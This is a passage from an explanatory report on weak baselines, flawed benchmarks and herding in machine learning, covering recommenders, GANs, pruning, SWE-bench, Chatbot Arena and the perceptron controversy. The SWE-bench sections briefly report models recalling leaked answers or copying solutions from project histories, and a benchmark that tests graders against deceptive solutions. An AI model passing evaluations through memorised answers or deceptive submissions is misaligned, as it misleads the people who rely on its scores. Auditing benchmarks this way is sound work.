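SpectralCF's failure had a different cause, the way its data was divided. It beat the best simple method by 50 percent on the training and test data its designers published. The paper described the split as random, but popular items were far too common in the test data for that. On a new random split, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular items to everyone. The designers didn't explain the discrepancy when asked.

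The study was itself biased, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues retuned the baselines but mostly ran the neural methods with the settings their designers had reported. Those designers had chosen the settings for the same datasets, so retuning would probably not have closed the larger gaps, though it might have reversed a close result such as NeuMF's. The study also doesn't show how well the other 11 methods worked, because the researchers couldn't reproduce them.

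### Copied baselines in metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together and different ones far apart, which is useful for recognizing faces or searching for images. Most new methods change the loss, the formula that the network minimizes during training. The classic contrastive loss dates from 2006:

[*d*ₚ − *m*₁]₊ + [*m*₂ − *d*ₙ]₊

Here *d*ₚ is the distance between two pictures of the same class, and *d*ₙ is the distance between two of different classes. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The loss therefore penalizes the network when pictures of the same class are further apart than *m*₁ or pictures of different classes are closer than *m*₂.

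*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss. Some of the low figures for that loss seemed to come from a single 2016 paper, which used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 pictures. For a related loss, the same paper set a threshold to 1, when the best value tends to be about 0.1. Most later papers copied the low figures instead of running the old losses themselves. A reader who saw the same poor baseline in a dozen papers could mistake it for a dozen measurements, the error described in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*.

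Musgrave and colleagues reran 14 image-matching methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network. They gave each method 50 rounds of automated tuning without using the test pictures, then averaged ten final runs. On the CUB200 dataset, the loss function from 2006 came first. The nearest match it found was correct for 68.1 percent of pictures, against 67.7 percent for the best newer method. Newer losses won on the other two datasets, by 85.5 to 81.8 percent and by 76.2 to 73.1 percent. Those leads are well outside the margin of error, so the field had made some progress in 13 years, but far less than the reported doubling of accuracy.

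Metric learning papers had other problems besides unequal tuning. A widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger network than its rivals, one that scores 7.6 points higher on CUB200 before any metric learning. A 2019 paper gained 2 points from a trick mentioned in its code but not in its text. Most papers also used test scores to decide when to stop training. Musgrave and colleagues found some of these problems with the help of public code, several years after the first of these papers appeared.

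### Image generators and plain training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of one network that makes pictures and another that tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many losses for GANs, with no agreement on which was best. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of them on four datasets, using the same network design. The researchers tried 100 random settings of each loss on each dataset, then trained the best setting 50 more times. Reproducing the experiments would take one graphics processor almost seven years.

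Lucic and colleagues found that most of the GANs could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a "bad" one with a lot of tuning could beat a "good" one with little. They saw no evidence that any variant consistently beat a loss from the original 2014 paper, but their results do show some differences. The score measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better. A variant called WGAN had a better average score than the 2014 loss on all four datasets, though on two of them the difference was within the variation between runs. A modified WGAN scored 30.0 on photographs of faces, against 55.0 for the 2014 loss, but did three times worse on handwritten digits. The choice of loss evidently mattered for a particular dataset. Lucic and colleagues recommended reporting how scores vary with the amount of tuning, since a single best score means little.

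Domain generalization means training a model on data from several sources, such as a few hospitals, so that it works at a new one. The baseline, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the pooled data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared this baseline with eight specialized algorithms on seven datasets. The study tried 20 random settings of each algorithm for each test and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

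Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no specialized algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When they chose the settings using data from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy and the best specialized algorithm 67.2. Ordinary training also beat the best published results, for example by 67.5 to 65.5 percent on a dataset of household objects. They didn't conclude that this refuted earlier work, because their bigger network and more varied training pictures might help the other algorithms too.

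The one large exception was an artificial dataset of colored digits, on which an algorithm called invariant risk minimization scored 70.2 percent and ordinary training 58.5. The researchers got this result only when they chose the settings by looking at data from the new source. The advantage disappeared when they chose the settings using data from the training sources. A real user wouldn't have the new data, so the algorithm wasn't yet useful, although it may have been promising. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that anyone who proposes an algorithm should also say how to choose its settings.

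### Papers that compared with almost nothing

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing some of its parameters. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers to find the best technique but couldn't tell which it was. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and even the most common combination appeared in only 22 of them. Researchers had also reinvented old ideas. An influential 2015 paper proposed removing the smallest parameters, which another researcher had done in 1989.

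Many papers have used pruning to shrink networks substantially with little or no loss of accuracy. But when Blalock and colleagues plotted published results together, pruning usually helped less than switching to a better network design. A paper can't show this if it compares its technique only with other pruning techniques, even if it tunes them all carefully.

Search engine researchers had received the same warning much earlier, in a 2009 review by Armstrong and colleagues that found no evidence of improvement in a decade on the standard task of ranking documents for a query. Lin (2018) recalls that review in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, then compares two recent papers on neural ranking with a carefully tuned combination of two old techniques. One technique scores documents by the query words they contain, and the other adds words from the top results to the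 query. The combination matched the best neural method in one paper, with an average precision of 0.297, and beat the best in the other by 0.299 to 0.272. An entry in a 2004 competition had reached 0.333 on the same collection.

Lin picked these examples to show that the problem still existed, so they aren't evidence of how common it was. He also excluded systems trained on large records of users' searches and clicks, where he thought neural networks plausibly help a lot. A follow-up, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), reviewed the published results on his test collection more systematically and again found no upward trend.

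### Did stronger baselines become normal?

By October 2018, other papers had cited Armstrong and colleagues' review more than 130 times, and researchers had held workshops on the issues it raised. Lin still found weak baselines easily. He thought researchers had less excuse for them than in 2009, when they could plead ignorance.

Later critics tried to make good baselines easier to run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a program that reruns their comparisons and lets others add an algorithm in a few lines of code. Blalock and colleagues released a similar library for pruning. Lucic's team released code and trained models with another GAN comparison, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018). *StudioGAN* (2022) put 30 existing GANs into one library and tested them under the same conditions.

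Unfair comparisons continued after they were first criticized. Five years after Lucic and colleagues' study, *StudioGAN* still listed practices that lead to unfair evaluation. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) examined fairness and comparison setups again, three years after Blalock and colleagues did. In recommender research, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger analysis by the same critics, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. The papers it covered all appeared before the first critique, so we can't tell from them whether researchers changed their habits afterwards.

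Researchers were still working on GANs in 2022 and on pruning in 2023, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) continues work on domain generalization, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had failed to find the reported gains. Continuing isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model that fails at a new hospital is as much of a problem as before. It does mean that the correction changed how researchers compared methods more clearly than it changed what they chose to work on.

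*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) suggests that such habits persist because reviewers value technical novelty, which leads researchers to emphasize a complicated new design even when the gain comes from tuning. In the paper's main example, another team retested several published improvements to models that process text in sequence. With equal tuning, a design that had barely changed since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt also suspect that the field's rapid growth contributes by leaving too few experienced reviewers. Their examples include lapses from their own papers.

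### A recent case where the gain survived

Developers now often train language models to solve math problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when a program verifies its answer. In April 2025, about three months after DeepSeek described its R1 model, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* raised questions about pitfalls and reproducibility in this work.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning are substantial and investigates their source. It identifies differences between a model before and after training, then changes the original model to reproduce them. One difference is consistency. In 16 answers to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, the trained model used an average of 3.2 different openings, while the original model used 15.6. Training may therefore only make the model more confident in answers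 it already tended to give.

Power sampling is a baseline that makes the original model favor its own likely answers more strongly, without further training. It didn't consistently recover the gain on AIME, so greater consistency doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. These tests limited answers to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and longer answers might give a different result.

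Replacing the original model's choices at only a few points worked better. With 256 attempts at each problem, the altered model was more likely than the fully trained one to solve it at least once. The number of attempts allowed can therefore change which model looks better, much as the tuning budget changed the ranking of GANs. But a simple baseline didn't make the gain from training vanish, and the remaining dispute is over whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones.

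### Can unreliable gains still add up?

Lipton and Steinhardt write that machine learning has progressed despite these lapses, which suggests a defense of the whole process. Suppose a field publishes 100 small improvements, and 90 do nothing while 10 each add a real point (again, the numbers are invented). Practitioners who try them all and keep what works could end up ten points ahead, even though nine in ten papers were wrong.

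This works only if the gains can be combined. Lin reports that Armstrong and colleagues tested this for search engines and found that techniques that improve a weak baseline often don't improve a strong one. A later study found that some of these techniques make a strong baseline worse. Someone also has to identify the ten good ideas, which is harder when all 100 papers report a gain.

Domain generalization gives the defense better support. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that their baseline did so well because of a bigger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, all of which other researchers had already developed for ordinary image classification. So the field could do more in 2020 than a decade earlier, but the specialized algorithms weren't the reason. A student who believed the published tables would design another algorithm when better training images might have helped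 more.

Lin accepts as valid another defense, that neural ranking was worth exploring even if it hadn't yet beaten the older methods. When researchers introduced language modeling to search in the 1990s, it wasn't clear that it ranked documents any better, but it gave them new ways to think about the problem. He would have had no complaint about papers that admitted their neural models fell short and claimed only to offer insight. But he observes that the top conferences practically required a win, so researchers who were exploring had good reason to claim one.

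## Benchmarks that a whole field shares

Reviewers who expect a new method to outperform earlier ones need an agreed way to compare them. In machine learning that is usually a benchmark, a fixed dataset and score that many groups use. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, trace the practice to government funders who wanted to know what their grants were achieving after the "AI winter" of the 1980s. They see advantages in it. A rich institution pays once to collect and label the data, and everyone else can compete without that expense. Thousands of researchers who have never met can also use the shared score to tell whether a method is an improvement without waiting for peer review.

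When a whole field shares a benchmark, every group has a reason to optimize the same number. Suppose every cow in a benchmark of animal photographs stands on grass. A method that detects grass will score well on cows, and methods built on it will inherit that weakness. Rerunning their code won't reveal the problem, because the flaw is in the benchmark.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

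Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code, a public catalog, to measure how far researchers had converged on the same datasets. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If researchers used a task's five datasets 60, 16, 12, 8 and 4 times, the coefficient would be 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

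Many of the popular datasets came from other tasks. In the median task, 62.5 percent of the datasets were made for that task, but 57.8 percent of the papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. Only 7.49 percent of image generation papers tested their methods on a dataset made for that purpose. Koch and colleagues don't condemn borrowing, which has helped methods spread, but a field that borrows a dataset can also pick up its quirks without meaning to.

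The datasets also came from few places. In one of the analyses, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses. In face recognition, corporations, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight main datasets. Two of the eight have since been withdrawn by their makers, one over serious ethical violations.

These figures can't distinguish herding from sensible coordination. Koch and colleagues point out that a benchmark needs many users before anyone can judge its quality, and that few institutions can afford to build a large one. Language research was a partial exception, where concentration grew more slowly and borrowing was much less common. The catalog's task labels are noisy because it depends on volunteers and automated searches.

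The paper won a best paper award in the new datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2021, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). Koch and colleagues doubted that rewarding people for making datasets would be enough, since researchers were already making many datasets that hardly anyone else used.

### Winners that depend on the choice of tasks

Many benchmarks average scores across several tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined how much the winner depends on which tasks are included. It took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and recalculated the average for smaller sets of tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and the order of the top three or top five differed in almost 60 of the 70 cases.

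They found the same instability elsewhere. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the overall winner didn't come first on any of the five tasks they list. Leaving out one task changed the winner in two of the four cases they show. Across 19 image tasks, the ranking on a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

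A change in the models' ranking isn't always important. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of the Transformer, so tiny differences in score could reorder them, and the number of different rankings doesn't show how far apart the models' scores were. Tasks may also rank models differently because they measure different skills.

The more serious charge is that a benchmark can favor a whole type of model. In GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, seven of the eight tasks involve judging how two or more pieces of text relate to each other. That suits Transformers, which can compare every word of one text with every word of the other. Dehghani and colleagues think an equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other designs. They didn't test this, and doing so would be very hard because the rival designs never received the same years of work. Still, a benchmark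 could in this way lead a field to misjudge how promising a research direction is, even if every score were accurate.

Reviewers help keep the benchmark in place. Dehghani and colleagues describe reviewers' familiar complaint that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset". They checked every paper on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE. A popular benchmark can still be flawed. About 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and correcting such errors changes the ranking of models with similar scores. In SNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model could often find the answer by reading only one of the two sentences.

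A new type of model also has to compete against designs that researchers have been tuning to the benchmark for years. Dehghani and colleagues accept that improving a popular design is a valid way to make progress, but ask how much further the field might have got by putting the same time, talent and computing power into a different one.

### New pictures for old tests

Another reason to distrust a shared test is that thousands of researchers have tried models on the same pictures and kept whatever scored well, so the winning models may be adapted to quirks of those pictures. In theory, enough attempts could make the scores meaningless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

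The researchers copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students took the role of the original student labelers. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched each label, which gave them 10,000 new pictures. They then tested a decade of published models on both the old and new sets.

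| Test set | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
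| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line predicted the new ImageNet accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

If one model scored 75 percent on the old pictures and another scored 80, the formula predicts about 63.1 and 68.6 on the new ones, so the lead grows from 5 points to about 5.6. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so leads grew much more.

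Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write *A* for a model's accuracy on a particular test set and *P* for its accuracy on the whole source from which that set is a sample:

*A*(old) − *A*(new) = [*A*(old) − *P*(old)] + [*P*(old) − *P*(new)] + [*P*(new) − *A*(new)]

The first bracket is the effect of adapting models to the old test pictures. The second is any difference in difficulty between the two sources, and the third is chance, which could account for only a point or so. The newest models lost the least, but they should have lost the most if adaptation had caused the drop, because they came after the most attempts on the old test.

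That left difficulty as the leading explanation, and a further experiment supported it. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled photographs, varying only how often the online workers had picked each photograph as an example of its label. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that most resembled the original in this respect, and by 3.2 points on a set of photographs that at least 70 percent of workers had picked. It rose by 2.1 points on the photographs that workers picked most often. These small differences in selection changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and a few models built to match it.

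Of two models, the one with the higher ImageNet score was almost always better on new pictures too, and this is the best evidence that competition on a shared benchmark produces real progress. Recht and colleagues also cite a study in which better ImageNet models, after retraining, usually did better on other picture datasets. Dehghani and colleagues, who are critical of benchmarks, report that a study of classification contests on the site Kaggle found no significant adaptation to the test data.

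Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out a form of adaptation that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount. The scores were also a poor guide to accuracy on new pictures, which matters to anyone who expects a model that scored 83 percent to get 83 percent of new pictures right.

A more basic limit is that the new test deliberately used the same labels, sources and procedure as the old one. It could therefore show whether the ranking was reliable, but not whether ImageNet was the right thing to compete on. It also provided no evidence about designs that researchers had abandoned early because they did badly on ImageNet.

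### SWE-bench Verified

The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested had at least not trained on the test pictures. Developers of language models can't be sure of the same, because they train their models on a large share of the public internet, which may include the test and its answers.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's report of a bug or a missing feature, along with the code as it stood at the time, and must write the change. It doesn't see the tests used to grade its work, some of which check that the new code solves the problem and others that nothing else has broken.

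Some problems in the first version of SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It released this subset in August with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Scores on it soon became standard in announcements of new models.

OpenAI withdrew its support 18 months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test were limiting the scores. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of those problems, or 59.4 percent, had serious flaws.

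In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

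The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 had trouble solving, but the 82 problems it represents are still 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 percent, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could fairly reach.

Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required an option that the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled that option from the software's history in its written reasoning. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

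OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5 could see the answers while it wrote its questions, but a second model checked the strongest cases for leaked answers.

The problems and tests had been public throughout those 18 months, so anyone could have audited them. OpenAI, the company behind the benchmark, did the audit after scores stalled, and it took several rounds of review by paid engineers. OpenAI competes with the other companies on the leaderboard, so it wasn't a neutral judge, but its findings also undermined its own scores.

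### SWE-bench Pro and its successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which compares models on the benchmark. The best pass rate climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

In July 2026, about five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI retracted its advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 tasks are broken.

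This time some of the flaws inflated models' scores. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70 percent, so the leader's 80.3 percent must include at least 10 points from broken tasks. Some of those points probably come from tests that check too little and pass incomplete solutions, a problem the engineers found in 9.4 percent of the benchmark.

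According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

No single test has taken over since. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives models looser instructions, closer to what a colleague would write, and adapts its tests to the solution a model submits. In Meta's ProgramBench, released in May 2026, a model must rebuild a program it can run but whose code it cannot read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* already reissues that test with changes meant to make it fairer. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a private test that Snowflake, a data company, built from 65 of its own code changes because it thinks developers increasingly tune models to public benchmarks. An internal version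 of the coding agent Snowflake sells solved 62 of the 65 in at least one of three tries.

For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) asked working engineers to write 100 new tasks. He checked that every grader gave full marks to a correct solution and none to unchanged code. For nearly half of the tasks, he also tested the grader on alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7, a gap that isn't statistically significant. Pigott chose tasks that are hard for current models, so scores below the 80 percent of early 2026 don't mean that coding models have got worse.

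More specialized benchmarks still repeat old mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that Northwestern University researchers reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets for AI systems that repair security bugs. Five were built for AI agents, and each of those failed to avoid at least one of nine known pitfalls. Many benchmarks in this area check only whether a patch stops the crash. On the researchers' own set of 112 bugs, the newest model they tried stopped the crash about 90 percent of the time but passed the tests written by the software's maintainers only about 61 percent of the time.

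Because the SWE-bench tasks were public, OpenAI and others could inspect them and find the bad tests, but models could also learn the answers. Pigott has published 24 of his tasks and kept 76 private. That protects the 76 from leaking into training data, but outsiders can't check them for flawed tests.

### Chatbot Arena

A benchmark that collects new questions every day should be safer from leaked answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests. The press and AI companies soon gave the ranking great weight.

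*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publishing only one version's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The effect resembles that of unequal tuning, because the best of 27 scores is likely to be inflated by luck.

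To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

They also argued that some companies could learn more from the site than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks.

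Singh and colleagues had a stake in the matter, since many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They began the study after noticing how rarely the site showed one of those models to voters.

LMArena's operators disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that a policy public since March 2024 let any company test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine. They called the 17-point gap between identical copies ordinary statistical noise. They also pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, scores ArenaHard, so gains there may not carry over to the site.

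The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied, correctly, that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions are assumed to differ. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is about 100 points if the standard deviation is 65 and about 15 points if it is 10. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive.

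New votes remove luck from a published score, but private testing still lets a company find out which version Arena's voters like best and release that one. LMArena says this is a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely the voters' taste matches what other users need, which the votes don't measure.

The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the operators' first replies, on Twitter, didn't address companies quietly dropping the scores of their weaker versions. Everyone else could have learned from those scores how well the companies were really doing, much as they could from research groups' unpublished failures.

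In response to the criticism, LMArena promised to say explicitly that every company may test several versions, and to mark which models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing, while its official list of retired models had 47. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena will label the released model's score provisional until it has collected 2,000 new votes. It did not agree to the paper's first recommendation, to publish the scores of versions that companies drop.

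## The long neglect of neural networks

In most of the cases so far, researchers expected too much of a research direction. They can also expect too little, as they did for a while with adversarial training. The best-known example is neural networks, the type of program behind most of the systems described in this report. Researchers largely abandoned them in the late 1960s, took them up again in the 1980s, and neglected them once more from the mid-1990s until about 2012. They did this openly, through conference debates, books and journals.

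### What Minsky and Papert proved

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by their weights and adds the results, and in early networks it switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron with money from the US military. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights could perform a task, his training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

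For some tasks, no setting of a single unit's weights and threshold works. The simplest is "exclusive-or", where the unit must switch on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. But then their sum also exceeds *t*, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

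Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In the table below, the hidden unit switches on only if both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. Each input that is on sends 1 to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
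| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Their proofs covered networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, fed by fixed units that each take input from some of the points in a picture. Such a network can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one fixed unit takes input from the whole picture. It can tell whether a figure is in one piece only if the units take input from more points as the picture grows, and from many hundreds each for a picture of 100 by 100.

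Minsky and Papert had a simpler proof for units that each see only a small area. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, so the network's total must be below the threshold, say by 1. Changing the left end joins the pieces, so the units there must raise the total by more than 1. A different change, at the right end, would also join them, so the units there must also raise the total by more than 1. Making both changes separates the figure again. But no unit sees both ends, so together the changes raise the total by more than 2, and the network wrongly reports a connected figure.

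An ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily. Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

### Why researchers left

According to what MIT News calls "computer science lore", neural networks were a major research area until critics killed them off in 1969. The critics' proofs are usually read as having ruled out further progress. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes this reading and argues that it prevailed because symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and explicit rules, had gained the funding and institutional support.

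Mikel Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *A Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), draws on interviews with many of the participants and shows that most had left the field before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out. They had known for years that single-layer networks were limited. A 1961 review used exclusive-or as its example of the limits, and Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962. They also knew that more layers would help, but nobody had a reliable rule for training them.

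At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965, Widrow turned to antennas that learn to ignore interference, where his single-layer training rule worked very well. At about the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money and ideas. It hired one of Minsky's former students and began building a robot called Shakey with symbolic methods. Its members still needed up to two years to persuade ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to fund the robot, because some of the people they had to convince disliked their background in perceptrons.

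Rosenblatt carried on, but he couldn't get money for a large machine. An official at the Office of Naval Research, his main sponsor, recalled that the office made grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had already chosen to back symbolic AI. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, a university colleague remembered larger grants that had "melted like summer snow", and blamed a law requiring military research to have direct military relevance.

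Minsky and Papert wanted to affect funding. Papert later wrote that part of their drive came from seeing money and energy "dissipated" on misleading applications. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, answered them in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and argued that the critics had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He cited work on deeper networks and called their potential "mostly unexplored", but readers couldn't check his optimism the way they could check Minsky and Papert's proofs.

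In his thesis, Olazaran holds that technical superiority can't explain why one side wins a scientific controversy, because the controversy decides what counts as superior. His own interviews make that hard to accept for neural networks. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group left the field largely because their experiments had stalled, which is the opposite of herding. But Olazaran is right that the proofs in *Perceptrons* didn't justify giving up on deeper networks, and many people read them as if they did. Papert said in 1988 that AI researchers had treated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

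Herding better explains what came next. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their approach. Neural networks, the main competitor, were absent partly because hardly anyone was funding them. By the 1980s, they had disappeared from AI textbooks, according to Communications of the ACM, and students who had never heard of them could hardly reassess them. In 1994, the professor leading an AI group in Manchester described neural networks as the field's most recent success, although they were as old as the field.

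### A fad, then a second neglect

The missing training rule became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article on backpropagation. The method measures the error at the output, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It needs units whose output changes smoothly, because a unit that jumps from off to on gives no gradient to follow.

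Bell Labs used such networks to read handwritten digits, and its system went into commercial check readers in 1996. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an estimate that the system at one point read more than 10 percent of all US checks. Attempts to use these networks on larger, more complex images went badly.

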